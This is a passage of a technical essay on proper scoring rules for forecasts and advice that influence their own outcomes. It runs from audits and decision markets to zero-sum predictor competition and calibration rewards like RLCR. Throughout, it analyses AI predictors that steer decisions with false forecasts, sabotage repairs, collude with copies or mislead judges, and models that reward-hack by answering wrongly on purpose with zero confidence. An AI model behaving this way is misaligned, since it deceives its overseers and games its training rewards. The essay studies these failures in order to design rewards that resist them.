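With two outcomes, this simplifies to (y₁ − p)(y₂ − p). If the outcomes are independent and both have probability q, its average is (q − p)², which is the misreporting penalty. Single estimates are noisy, but they are right on average for any n of at least two.

The forecaster who says 0.3 instead of 0.4 now expects to lose 0.001, while an honest one expects to lose nothing. The method also works for a single forecast if an accurate forecast exists. In the router example, reporting 0.9 loses 0.0064 on average and reporting 0.8 loses nothing.

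A particular bank either fails this year or doesn't, so the newspaper has no second outcome to compare. The method also removes some useful incentives. If it rains on half of all nights, the weather forecaster who says 0.5 every evening incurs no misreporting penalty, so she gains nothing by buying the radar. All three fixed points in the bank example would earn the same score. The method also doesn't penalize false claims about responses that never occur. A forecaster who scares every driver off one road by falsely predicting traffic jams no longer profits from the lie, but she isn't penalized for it.

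The estimate also assumes that nobody coordinates the outcomes. A predictor that also controls the assistant could make sure one router is fixed and another stays broken, then report 0.5 for both. The estimated penalty would be (1 − 0.5)(0 − 0.5) = −0.25, so the predictor would earn a bonus for sabotaging a repair. With n outcomes, the bonus is at most 0.25/(n − 1), which is much smaller for large groups.

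### Penalties from an audit

Chan keeps the ordinary score but adds an audit. The audit catches the expert with a probability that grows with the distance between p and q₀, the event's probability before the forecast affects it, and she loses c if caught. In Chan's "drift" model, the forecast pulls the event's probability towards itself, as in the router example. In the "reversion" model, a confident forecast pushes it towards one half, as when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay home.

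No strictly proper rule makes q₀ the best report in either model, however large c is, unless q₀ is 0, 0.5 or 1. The audit penalty has zero slope at q₀, so the predictor still gains from a small misreport. The best report is more extreme than q₀ under drift and closer to 0.5 under reversion. In the router example, if the chance of being caught is (p − q₀)², the best report under the Brier score falls from 0.90 without audits to 0.84 with c = 1 and 0.81 with c = 10.

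Chan's solution is to pay the expert a constant amount minus the audit cost. Her pay then depends on her report only through the audit, and reporting q₀ is best in both models. This payment isn't a proper scoring rule, since without the audit every report would earn the same. Honesty in this sense doesn't guarantee accuracy. If q₀ = 0.9 in the reversion model, reporting 0.9 lowers the actual probability to 0.64.

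Chan acknowledges that the model assumes q₀ is known, and that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true probability. Chan also doubts that anyone could impose an audit cost on an algorithm. In training, a penalty is easy to subtract from the reward but hard to compute correctly. If a second model estimates q₀, its estimate becomes part of the reward, and the policy can gain by misleading that model just as it could by misleading a judge.

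### Freezing the predictor and the record

Freezing an auxiliary predictor protects its parameters but not its inputs. The support assistant could no longer gain by urging customers to press "solved" too early, but it could still gain from the false claim about a line reset. A frozen predictor also becomes less accurate as the assistant's behavior changes. If the company retrains the predictor every month, the assistant can again gain from corrupting the training data, provided its reward covers more than one month.

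Fixing the record means collecting the outcomes before the policy produces anything. A commenter in *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* recommends doing this and using a scoring program too simple for the AI to hack. *RLP* and VR-CLI also collect the outcomes first. Because the policy can't change the outcomes, the classical guarantee holds for any report it makes about the record.

This arrangement suits forecasting better than customer support. The company can test its predictor on last month's tickets, but it can't score a new reply against them, because the old outcomes followed different replies. Old records also become less relevant over time. Another commenter sees an advantage in hidden forecasts, because if the answers to hide are chosen at random after the system has answered, the system can't distinguish its training cases from the rest.

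Training on a fixed historical record also doesn't determine what the predictor will do once people read its forecasts because, as Rubi and Johannes point out, the record contains no cases in which the predictor's own forecast changed the outcome. A predictor that ignores its influence, one that forecasts a world without itself, and one that picks the most predictable fixed point could all have the same training score. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training would produce a predictor that makes each forecast without considering its effect on later ones, but they know of no way to make this more likely.

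## Scoring advice that will be followed

People often ask for forecasts to choose between actions. A company could ask how likely each of several repairs is to work and then try the most promising one. It would see only that repair's outcome, so it could never check the other forecasts. The forecaster would also influence which of its forecasts the company checks.

Suppose the company knows two fixes for a router and has time to try one. Fix A, a new filter, works with probability 0.6, and fix B, a restart, works with probability 0.05. The adviser is a trained predictor that predicts both probabilities correctly, and its reward is the Brier score of its forecast for the fix that the company tries. An honest forecast earns −0.24 on average if the company tries A and about −0.05 if it tries B, so the adviser gets a higher reward when the company tries B. It can get the company to choose B by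 reporting 0.05 for B and 0.01 for A. The company then restarts each router, and about 5% of them recover, as the adviser forecast. The adviser's record looks excellent because nobody tests its false forecast for A.

In Hudson's medical version, patients of a certain type have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A predictor can report a 90% risk without the care and a higher risk with it, which leads the hospital to withhold the care. Its expected Brier score is then −0.09, compared with −0.16 if it reports honestly and the hospital provides the care.

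### An impossibility result

In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule of the usual kind solves this problem. The result has four premises:

- A single adviser forecasts the outcome of every available action.
- The principal always takes the action whose forecast she likes best.
- She sees the outcome of that action only, so the payment cannot depend on what the other actions would have done.
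- The payment is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike. If "solved" and "unsolved" swapped places in both the forecast and the result, the adviser would receive the same amount.

Under these premises, no payment rule can both give the adviser a strict incentive to forecast the chosen action's outcome honestly and always lead the principal to the action she would choose if she knew the true probabilities.

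With two outcomes, the reason is that the honest-score curve G is lowest at 0.5. Symmetry makes the curve a mirror image around 0.5, and strict propriety makes it bend upward everywhere. In Othman and Sandholm's example, one action succeeds half the time and another a quarter of the time. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest forecast earns −0.69 on average for the better action and −0.56 for the worse one. The adviser therefore reports 0.2 for the better action, and the principal takes the worse one.

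Markets have the same problem. Robin Hanson proposed in 1999 that a decision maker could run one prediction market for each action, take the action that looks best, and cancel all bets in the other markets. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows how this can fail. A company's markets give solar power a 2/3 chance of turning a profit and wind power a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that the chance for solar is really 1/3. If she says so, the company invests in wind, and she earns nothing because she did not improve the forecast for wind. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company makes the worse investment, solar, and she earns an average of 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast, under a version of the Brier score that counts both outcomes.

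A principal can avoid the impossibility result by sometimes taking another action, by paying more for some outcomes than others, or by consulting a second adviser.

### Sometimes trying the other action

Chen and colleagues have the principal choose at random, with probabilities that may depend on the forecasts. If she takes action a with probability φ(a), the adviser receives

S(pₐ, y) / φ(a),

where pₐ is its forecast for that action. The division makes up for how rarely she tests each forecast. On average, the adviser earns the sum of its expected scores for all the actions, as if she had tried every one of them.

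Suppose the company tries the fix with the higher forecast 99% of the time and the other fix 1% of the time. An honest adviser then expects −0.24 for A and −0.0475 for B, or about −0.29 in total. The total is the same whichever fix the company favors, so the adviser gains nothing by steering it towards B. Reporting 0.01 for A would lower the expected total by 0.35. Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If the assistant might pick any question, and gives more weight to questions that were unlikely to be picked, students have no reason to neglect any of them.

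The method requires the company to sometimes try the fix it believes is worse. For the router, this lowers the average chance of success by only about half a percentage point, but some actions are too dangerous to try. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market can give strict incentives for honesty about every action only if every action has some chance of being taken. With a single adviser, the principal can rule out an action after certain forecasts, but these are rare exceptions, since each has other forecasts arbitrarily close to it after which she must be willing to take any action.

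The principal must also be able to keep her word. Hudson points out that people often cannot commit to taking a sufficiently bad action, and may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose. If the adviser knows that the principal will never take an action that sounds disastrous, it can keep her from testing any given action by forecasting that the action will end in disaster.

Rare tests also make the adviser's reward erratic. When the company tries B, it multiplies the adviser's score by 100. An honest forecast of 0.05 then scores −0.25 if the restart fails and −90.25 if it works. The standard deviation of the reward is about 2, compared with 0.1 if the company always tried A and used the plain Brier score. A training run would need about 400 times as many examples to estimate the average reward equally well. Cutting the chance of trying B from 1% to 0.01% would multiply that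 number by 100. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance scheme that moves the risk from a market's creator to a third party. This may help a firm with a limited budget, but it doesn't remove the need to take bad actions.

### Selling the adviser shares

A company that always wants to try the best fix can reward success as well as accuracy. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, studies an adviser that recommends one action and forecasts its outcome for a principal who always follows the recommendation. A decision scoring rule determines the adviser's payment. The rule is proper if the adviser maximizes its expected payment by recommending an action with the highest expected utility for the principal and forecasting the outcome honestly.

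For a fix that either works (y = 1) or fails (y = 0), one such rule is

2py − p².

This is the tilted Brier score that keeps an assistant from sabotaging a repair. An honest report earns q² on average under it. The expected scores for the two fixes follow.

| Recommended fix | Chance of success | Brier score | 2py − p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | −0.2400 | 0.3600 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.0475 | 0.0025 |

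The adviser now recommends A. It also has a reason to forecast A honestly, since reporting 0.9 would lower its expected score from 0.36 to 0.27. If it recommended B and claimed a 0.6 chance of success, its expected score would be −0.30.

Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret such rules as a sale of shares in the principal's project. Under 2py − p², an adviser that reports p buys 2p shares for p² in total, and each share pays 1 if the fix works. The price per share starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 with each tenth of a share bought. An adviser that has recommended A keeps buying until the price reaches 0.6, the value of a share. It then owns 1.2 shares, which cost 0.36 and are worth 0.72 on average. If it had recommended B, it would have stopped at a tenth of a share. Owning shares makes the adviser want the fix to work, and the number it buys reveals its forecast.

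They prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper decision scoring rule gives or sells shares in this way. In the simplest setting, the payment is

n(m) u − c(m).

Here m is the expected utility the adviser reports, u is the utility the principal actually gets, n(m) is the number of shares, and c(m) is their total price. n(m) cannot be negative or fall as m rises. A fixed share of the project, with no sale, is also proper. It rewards good recommendations, but the adviser has no strict incentive to report m honestly because its payment doesn't depend on m.

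### Only the expected utility

If a fix can only work or fail, the forecast is a single probability. With three or more outcomes, the principal might want the probability of each, but Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a proper decision scoring rule cannot give the adviser a strict incentive to report anything about the recommended action's outcomes except their expected utility.

Suppose the company gives a utility of 0 to a dead router, 0.5 to one that works only by cable, and 1 to one that works fully. Fix C always leaves the router working only by cable. Fix D repairs it fully half the time and leaves it dead the other half. Both have an expected utility of 0.5. If an honest adviser earned noticeably more for recommending C, it would still recommend C after a small improvement made D the better choice. If it earned more for D, it would make the opposite mistake. So the adviser must earn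 the same for recommending C, D, or any blend of the two.

The honest-score curve, which becomes a surface when there are three outcomes, is therefore level across these forecasts. Where the surface is level, misreporting doesn't lower the adviser's expected score, for the same reason that a rule is not strictly proper if its curve has a straight segment. The adviser could recommend D but report a blend of C and D and expect the same score. The company would learn that the fix is worth 0.5 but not how likely it is to leave the router dead.

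Paying the adviser for accuracy about the separate outcomes would distort the recommendation. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of a Brier score with a maximum of 1. If the best action makes m outcomes equally likely, an honest forecast earns 1/m. If a bad action leads to one terrible outcome for certain, an honest forecast earns 1, so the adviser recommends the bad action.

There are some exceptions. If the principal holds private evidence, such as the result of a line test, she can use an ordinary proper rule to score the adviser's forecast of that evidence, because the recommendation cannot change the evidence. Chen and colleagues show that a principal can also elicit the full forecast if she always finds a blend of two equally good prospects worse than either one. A principal who maximizes expected utility does not meet this condition, because she is indifferent to such blending.

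The shares also require a trustworthy measure of utility. The company can check whether a router is working a week later. If it used a judge's rating of the reply, the adviser would own shares in that rating and could raise their value by misleading the judge.

### No negative shares

An adviser with a negative number of shares has sold the project short. It gains when the project fails, so it would recommend the worst action available. The plain Brier score puts an adviser in this position whenever its forecast p is below 0.5, because the number of shares is the slope of the honest-score curve at p, which for Brier is 2p − 1. An adviser that forecasts 0.6 for A holds 0.2 shares in its success, but one that forecasts 0.05 for B is short by 0.9 shares.

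The Brier score ranks actions correctly if they all have at least an even chance of success. For example, it favors a fix that works 90% of the time over one that works 60% of the time. It can misrank actions when forecasts fall below one half, even with a small bonus for success. With a bonus of 0.5, the adviser holds 2p − 0.5 shares, which is negative for any forecast below 0.25. It would recommend A over B, because their expected scores are 0.06 and −0.02. But if the best available fix worked 30% of the time, an honest forecast for it would have an expected score of −0.06, and the adviser would recommend B instead. The number of shares must therefore be zero or more at every forecast the adviser might make, which for the Brier score requires a bonus of 1. The same condition applies to a language model rewarded for both its answer and its stated confidence, since it chooses the answer whose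 success it forecasts.

The condition also limits what a principal can do with several experts. Traders in ordinary markets can sell short, which helps prices reflect bad news. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that a mechanism for choosing actions generally cannot allow short selling, because no expert may profit when the project goes badly. Their theorem applies when the other experts' evidence doesn't rule out any belief a given expert might hold. If one expert's evidence settles which action is best, the principal can safely use the Brier score to pay another expert for forecasting the result.

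The principal also cannot pay experts by how much their evidence changes her mind, as a prediction market does. If two pieces of evidence lead an expert to expect the same utility, she must pay the expert the same amount for either one, even if only one of them changes the decision. An expert whose evidence turns out to be useless can still expect a profit from the shares. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's pay in advance, based on how much the principal would pay to learn that expert's evidence.

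### Advisers with a stake in the decision

An adviser may also have its own stake in the decision. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) describes a mayor planning a town ceremony who asks a weather forecaster for the chance of rain. The mayor will rent a banquet hall if the chance is above some threshold and use the park otherwise. The forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the town rents it.

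Suppose the threshold is 0.4, the true chance of rain is 0.3, and a rental is worth 0.1 to the forecaster, in the same units as her Brier score. If she reports just over 0.4, her expected score falls by about 0.01, but she gains 0.1 from the rental. The mayor can remove this incentive by subtracting 0.1 from her payment whenever the town rents the hall. Her payment and private benefit then add up to an ordinary Brier score, so honest reporting again maximizes her expected total. Boutilier proves that every proper payment in this setting is a proper score minus the forecaster's own benefit from the decision.

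Because of the subtraction, the forecaster may refuse to take part. If she expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway, saying nothing is worth 0.1 to her. To be sure of getting a forecast, the mayor has to make honesty worth at least as much to her as the decision she would like best. This is expensive when their interests conflict but not when they agree.

The mayor may not know exactly how much the rental is worth to the forecaster. If he knows only that it is between 0.08 and 0.12, he can subtract 0.10, and the forecaster can then gain at most 0.02 by changing the decision. Since the Brier penalty is the square of the misreport, she will lie only if the true chance of rain is within about 0.14 of the threshold. The harm is limited because the mayor is almost indifferent between the hall and the park near the threshold. Boutilier proves general bounds. If the principal knows each of the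 adviser's possible benefits to within a range of width δ, the adviser can gain at most 2δ by lying. The bound falls to δ if the principal always uses the same point in each range, such as the midpoint.

Boutilier's model assumes that the action doesn't affect the outcome, just as the ceremony doesn't affect the weather. When the action does affect the outcome, the principal can make the same subtraction from a payment in shares. However, an AI adviser's stake may be hard to measure. If the company also rewards short replies, the adviser has a stake in recommending whichever fix takes fewer words to explain. The company can calculate that stake because it wrote the reward, but it has no formula for a preference that the adviser picked up in earlier training.

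### Advisers who can act on the outcome

Some advisers can also change the outcome after giving their forecast. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) arrive at a condition much like the ban on negative shares. An adviser that can never gain from a worse outcome has no reason to recommend a bad action or to spoil a good one.

Shares can also encourage useful work, but they do so more when the forecast is high. Suppose that after giving its forecast, the adviser can raise the chance of success by ten percentage points, through work it will do only if its expected reward rises by more than 0.05. Under 2py − p², an adviser that forecast 0.6 owns 1.2 shares, so the work adds 0.12 to its expected reward and is worth doing. An adviser that forecast 0.05 owns 0.1 shares, so the work adds only 0.01. If the company gave every adviser one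 extra share, the work would be worthwhile in both cases and the penalty for misreporting would stay the same. But luck would play a larger part in the adviser's reward, which would make the penalty harder to learn from.

Protection against sabotage becomes expensive when many people could commit it. Shi and colleagues show that, with n agents, the principal must in the worst case pay about n times as much as she would without this protection. This is presumably because everyone who could do harm needs a stake in success.

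### Two predictors in competition

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule but replaces the single adviser with two or more predictors, who each forecast the outcome of every action. For each action, the principal believes whichever forecast she likes best, then takes the action that looks best. Each predictor receives its own proper score for the chosen action minus the average score of the others, so the payments always add up to zero.

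Suppose two predictors both know the true chances for A and B. If both are honest, the company tries A and each predictor scores 0. Three kinds of lie are possible:

- One predictor reports 0.01 for A. The company believes the other's forecast of 0.6 and tries A anyway, and the liar loses 0.35.
- One predictor reports 0.9 for B. The company tries B, and the liar loses 0.72.
- Both predictors report 0.01 for A. The company tries B and each scores 0, but either of them could have gained 0.35 by telling the truth about A.

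None of these is an equilibrium, because in each one at least one predictor would gain by changing only its own report. B is still easier to predict than A, but this raises both predictors' scores equally, so it cancels when the company subtracts one score from the other.

Hudson proves that if all the predictors know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the principal takes the action she likes best and every predictor honestly forecasts its outcomes. The principal learns the probability of each outcome, not only the expected utility, and doesn't have to tell anyone how much she values each outcome. A further theorem shows that a symmetric scoring rule can achieve this only if it is zero-sum, so this kind of honesty is unlikely to arise by accident.

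If the principal always believes the more favorable forecast, predictors can't make a good action look bad by being falsely pessimistic. Averaging the forecasts also works when there are two predictors and the principal maximizes expected utility. With three or more, one honest predictor may not be able to raise the average enough to get an action chosen when all the others disparage it. An earlier version of Hudson's paper shows that averaging works again if predictors can form coalitions, because they can then join forces to profit from a lie.

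Forecasts for the actions that the principal doesn't take are less reliable. Predictors gain nothing by lying about them, but they lose only if the lie is so large that a rival could profit by getting that action chosen. This matters if a developer wants to train a policy on the predicted results of several candidate actions but can carry out only one. In such cases, Hudson has the principal choose at random among the actions she finds acceptable, which gives the predictors a strict incentive to be honest about all of them. With a single adviser, she would also have to risk actions she considers disastrous.

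A large number of actions need not be a great obstacle. The principal can split them into two groups, ask what would happen if she continued the search within each group, and keep the better group, repeating until one action is left. With 1,000 actions, she would need about ten comparisons.

### What happened in training

Hudson tested the method on small neural networks in an invented world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A separate network with random settings supplied the true probabilities. A simulated principal chose actions at random, favoring those with higher predicted utility. Hudson deliberately made the training reward manipulation by having each update take into account how the forecasts affected the principal's choice.

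Predictors trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about the action the principal took. Their accuracy across all actions rose, then fell sharply, and the principal's utility leveled off early. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy improved, and the principal's utility reached a higher level.

In one version of zero-sum training, the predictor competed against an exact copy of itself. In the other, it competed against a slightly different forecast that the same network produced with random parts switched off. Each update treated the rival's forecast as fixed.

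With an exact copy, the two scores are always equal, so any change in the principal's choice is multiplied by a difference of zero and drops out of the update. This amounts to a stop-gradient on the principal's choice, so the success of the exact copy is little evidence about the effect of competition itself. The version with different forecasts is more informative. In a second experiment, with predictors that had already learned to manipulate, this version removed the manipulation faster and more completely than a stop-gradient did, though its advantage over the exact copy was not statistically significant.

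### A simpler division of labor

Oesterheld objected to an early version of this proposal that a simpler scheme achieves much of the same result. One predictor recommends an action and receives a share of the principal's utility. Another forecasts the result of the recommended action and receives an ordinary proper score. In the router example, the recommender chooses A because it receives a share of the utility. The forecaster then reports 0.6, because it can't influence the choice and gains nothing by lying. The two predictors don't need the same information.

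Hudson mainly replied that paying in shares requires the principal to specify her utility function, which is often difficult. An outcome might also change what she values or her ability to report it. Oesterheld answered that the principal needs to rate only the outcome that occurs. Under the zero-sum method, she has to compare forecasts of everything that might follow from each action, and the predictors have an incentive to look for actions whose forecasts impress her. He granted that the zero-sum method suits a wider range of preferences, including those that don't reduce to expected utility.

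Oesterheld's scheme seems better for routers, since the company can easily record whether a router works. The zero-sum method has a clearer advantage when an action could corrupt the principal's judgment of its results, because she chooses between forecasts before any action has affected her.

### Unequal information and collusion

The zero-sum theorem assumes that all the predictors have the same information. Suppose one predictor knows the true chances, while its rival believes that A works with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.4. If the informed predictor is honest, the company tries A, and the predictor earns 0.09, the square of its rival's error. If it reports 0.3 for A, the company believes the rival's forecast for B and tries B. The informed predictor then earns 0.12, because its rival is more wrong about B, so the informed predictor does better by hiding the good fix. Hudson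 leaves unequal information to future work.

Two copies of the same model would have nearly the same information, but they might collude. Since the scores add up to zero, the copies cannot both gain from a joint lie, but neither loses by it. If both report 0.01 for A, each scores 0, just as if both had been honest. The only deterrent is that either copy could gain by telling the truth while the other lies. This deterrent fails if each copy expects the other to match its report, because it then expects to score 0 whatever it reports. Even a slight preference for B would then give the copies a reason to lie together.

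In Hudson's experiments, the updates held the rival's forecast fixed, so training never rewarded this kind of coordination. A more capable model might still coordinate if it reasons about what its copy will do.

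## Rewarding answers together with stated confidence

A language model that answers a question and states its confidence is like an adviser whose principal always follows the recommendation. The trainer grades the answer the model writes, so the model's choice of answer also determines q, the probability that the grader marks it right. The report p is the stated confidence, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Several groups have trained models with rewards that depend on both p and y, and their experiments are the closest test so far of the theory of decision scoring.

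### A perfect score for a wrong answer

Suppose a trainer wants honest confidence and uses the Brier score, −(p − y)², as the whole reward. On a hard question, the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If it gives that answer and reports 0.4, its expected score is −0.24. If it writes "Unknown" and reports 0, the grader marks the answer wrong, as the model predicted, and the score is 0, the highest possible. The logarithmic score has the same flaw. Even when a model can't be sure of giving a right answer, it can nearly always give one that is sure to be wrong, so it can earn a perfect score on nearly every question without trying to answer it.

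Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It requires no skill, but is otherwise the same trick as leaving out the one setting that would fix the router.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model that could answer 63% of the questions in HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs, and trained it further with the Brier score as the only reward. Accuracy fell to zero, with the model writing empty or trivial answers and reporting a confidence of 0.

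They then applied the same reward only to the text after the answer, where the model discusses its uncertainty and states its confidence as a number. Accuracy stayed at 62%. The update gave the words of the answer no credit for the score, so it worked much like a stop-gradient on the outcome. The model learned to forecast its answers without learning to choose answers that were easy to forecast.

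### Adding a reward for being right

Damani and colleagues' own method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), adds 1 for a right answer:

y − (p − y)².

As with the bonus for a fixed router, an honest forecast now earns q² on average. In the example above, trying earns 0.16 on average, compared with 0 for failing on purpose. Their theorem shows that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when p = q, because the added 1 doesn't depend on p. It also shows that, among answers reported with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward, because q² rises with q.

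They trained the open model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, removing none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs to vary the difficulty. They used GRPO without its usual division by the group's standard deviation, which can distort stated confidence. To measure calibration, they sorted answers into ten bins by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins. The last two columns below are averages over six datasets the model had not trained on.

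| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained on correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone reported confidence above 90% for almost every answer. RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On mathematics problems it reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy almost unchanged. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the instruction to discuss uncertainty. The correctness-only model still had an error of 0.34 with that instruction, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without it.

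The classifier in the third row is a second model trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its predictions were not part of the first model's reward, so they gave that model no reason to fail on purpose. On the mathematics problems, the classifier was as well calibrated as RLCR, but it requires training and running a second large model. RLCR's confidence was far from reliable on unfamiliar datasets, where the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted each other.

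Later work builds on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026), for instance, starts from correctness minus the Brier loss and also uses confidence the model states during its reasoning.

### RLCR as a share rule

When y = 1, the RLCR reward is 1 − (1 − p)², or 2p − p². When y = 0, it is −p². Both cases fit one formula:

2py − p².

This is the rule under which a router adviser buys 2p shares in its own recommendation for a total of p². RLCR is therefore a proper decision scoring rule of the kind Oesterheld and Conitzer characterized.

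The same algebra shows what happens if the trainer cares more about calibration and multiplies the Brier term by k. Since y² = y, the reward becomes

y − k(p − y)² = (1 − k + 2kp)y − kp².

The model now holds 1 − k + 2kp shares. This number is 1 − k at p = 0, so it is non-negative for every p only if k is at most 1. With k = 2, it is negative whenever the model reports less than 0.25, which means a wrong answer earns more reward than a correct one. If the trainer instead adds an unclipped logarithmic score to the correctness reward, the model holds 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)) shares, which falls without limit as p approaches 0.

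Damani and colleagues' formal condition is that the bonus for a right answer must be at least as large as the maximum amount by which the scoring rule ever scores a wrong answer above a right one at the same stated confidence. They summarize this as requiring a bounded scoring rule, but twice the Brier score is bounded and still fails when the bonus is 1. The rule also doesn't have to be bounded everywhere. One reward that Tan and colleagues tested gives p for a right answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. The penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, but the reward for a right answer exceeds the reward for a wrong one by −ln(1 − p), which is never negative.

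With k = 2, an honest model's expected reward is 2q² − q, which falls until q = 0.25, then rises and reaches 0 again at q = 0.5. A model with a 40% chance of being right is between these two thresholds. It holds a positive number of shares, so switching to a slightly worse answer would lower its expected reward, but that reward is −0.08, and it would earn 0 by giving up completely.

| Reward | Shares at report p | Negative below | Giving up pays below |
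|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 2p | never | never |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 4p − 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Correctness + log | 1 + ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| Brier alone | 2p − 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Log alone | ln(p/(1 − p)) | 0.50 | 1 |

### A test for any reward of this kind

Tan and colleagues consider every reward that pays some smooth function f(p) for a right answer and g(p) for a wrong one. They call such a scheme non-hackable if honest confidence is always optimal and the expected reward for an honest answer never falls as q rises. They prove that a scheme has these properties exactly when

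- f′(p)/(p − 1) and g′(p)/p are equal at every p,
- their common value is never positive, and
- f(p) is at least as large as g(p) as p approaches 0.

The first two conditions make the scheme proper. The third concerns the number of shares, f(p) − g(p). In a proper scheme this number can only rise with p, so checking the third condition at zero confidence is enough. RLCR meets all three conditions because the common value is −2 and both rewards are 0 at zero confidence. With k = 2, the scheme fails the third condition because a right answer at zero confidence earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0.

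The plain correctness reward also meets these conditions, though it gives no incentive to report confidence honestly. If the common value is strictly negative everywhere, the honest report is the only optimal one.

Tan and colleagues reach the same family of rewards through a quiz taken from work by Kalai and colleagues on why language models make things up. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), so answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Suppose there is one quiz for each value of t, and a model that reports confidence p answers every quiz where t is below p. An honest model then answers only when its expected score is positive, and an answer that is more likely to be right can only raise its expected total. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is a weighted sum of such quizzes,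 plus a constant for right answers that is at least as large as the constant for wrong ones.

RLCR gives the quiz with threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t), so quizzes with larger penalties for mistakes count for less. The reward that gives p for a correct answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one weights all quizzes equally. Rewarding correctness alone is equivalent to using only the quiz with t = 0, which has no penalty for mistakes.

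### Accuracy by difficulty

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the same family, with each of these rewards, and also omitted GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In their modified version of HotpotQA, easy questions keep both relevant paragraphs, medium questions keep one, and hard questions keep neither. BigMath and DeepMath are collections of math problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after training.

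| Reward | HotpotQA-Modified: easy | Medium | Hard | DeepMath: easy | Hard | BigMath: easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 | 53.1 | 41.9 | 95.4 | 32.3 |
| Brier alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Log alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 | 51.1 | 39.8 | 95.3 | 31.2 |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 95.3 | 31.9 |
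| Correctness + log | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 93.9 | 27.5 |
| Correctness + 0.19 × log, clipped | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 53.3 | 42.6 | 95.0 | 31.4 |

Without a bonus for right answers, the model stopped answering on every dataset. With the bonus and a doubled Brier term, it exploited the reward on only some of the modified HotpotQA questions. Compared with training on correctness alone, it gave 16% fewer right answers on easy questions, 45% fewer on medium ones and 54% fewer on hard ones. The logarithmic version, which has a higher threshold for giving up, reduced right answers further at every level. On DeepMath, the model collapsed completely under both rewards.

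Selective hacking could be hard to notice. Tan and colleagues point out that overall accuracy may still rise during training, because the model improves on the questions it attempts while giving up on others.

The last row shows how to use the logarithmic rule safely. The model could state only whole percentages, which the trainers converted so that the lowest report was 1/202, or about 0.5%. They also multiplied the logarithmic term by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19. With that weight, the number of shares would turn negative only for reports below 1/203, which the model could not make.

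### Where the predicted hacking did not appear

On the hard third of BigMath, the model trained only on correctness was right 32% of the time, well below both thresholds for giving up. Yet the doubled Brier term lowered accuracy by almost nothing, and the logarithmic term lowered it by about five points. On the unmodified HotpotQA questions, where correctness-only training reached 66%, neither reward lowered accuracy by more than about one point. The hack also did not appear when Tan and colleagues trained another model, Qwen3-4B, on DeepMath.

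On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B gave up more often than the theory predicts. When trained on correctness, it scored 53% on the easy third, so its chance of being right must have been above 0.5 on some of those questions. Above 0.5, trying earns more reward than giving up under the doubled Brier term, but the model gave up on those questions too. Giving up may have spread as a general habit, which raises the reward only if the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. That would fit the four datasets, since overall accuracy was about 42% on the modified HotpotQA questions and 45% on DeepMath, the two where the model hacked the reward, and about two thirds on the others. But the evidence covers only four datasets and one model, and Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

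Damani and colleagues had similarly mixed results with the logarithmic rule. In a toy task, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next one. When trained with RLCR, it was right 34% of the time. When trained with the logarithmic term, it gave an invalid answer and zero confidence on nearly every question, and its accuracy was 0. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the logarithmic term was 59.5% accurate, only a few points below the correctness-only model.

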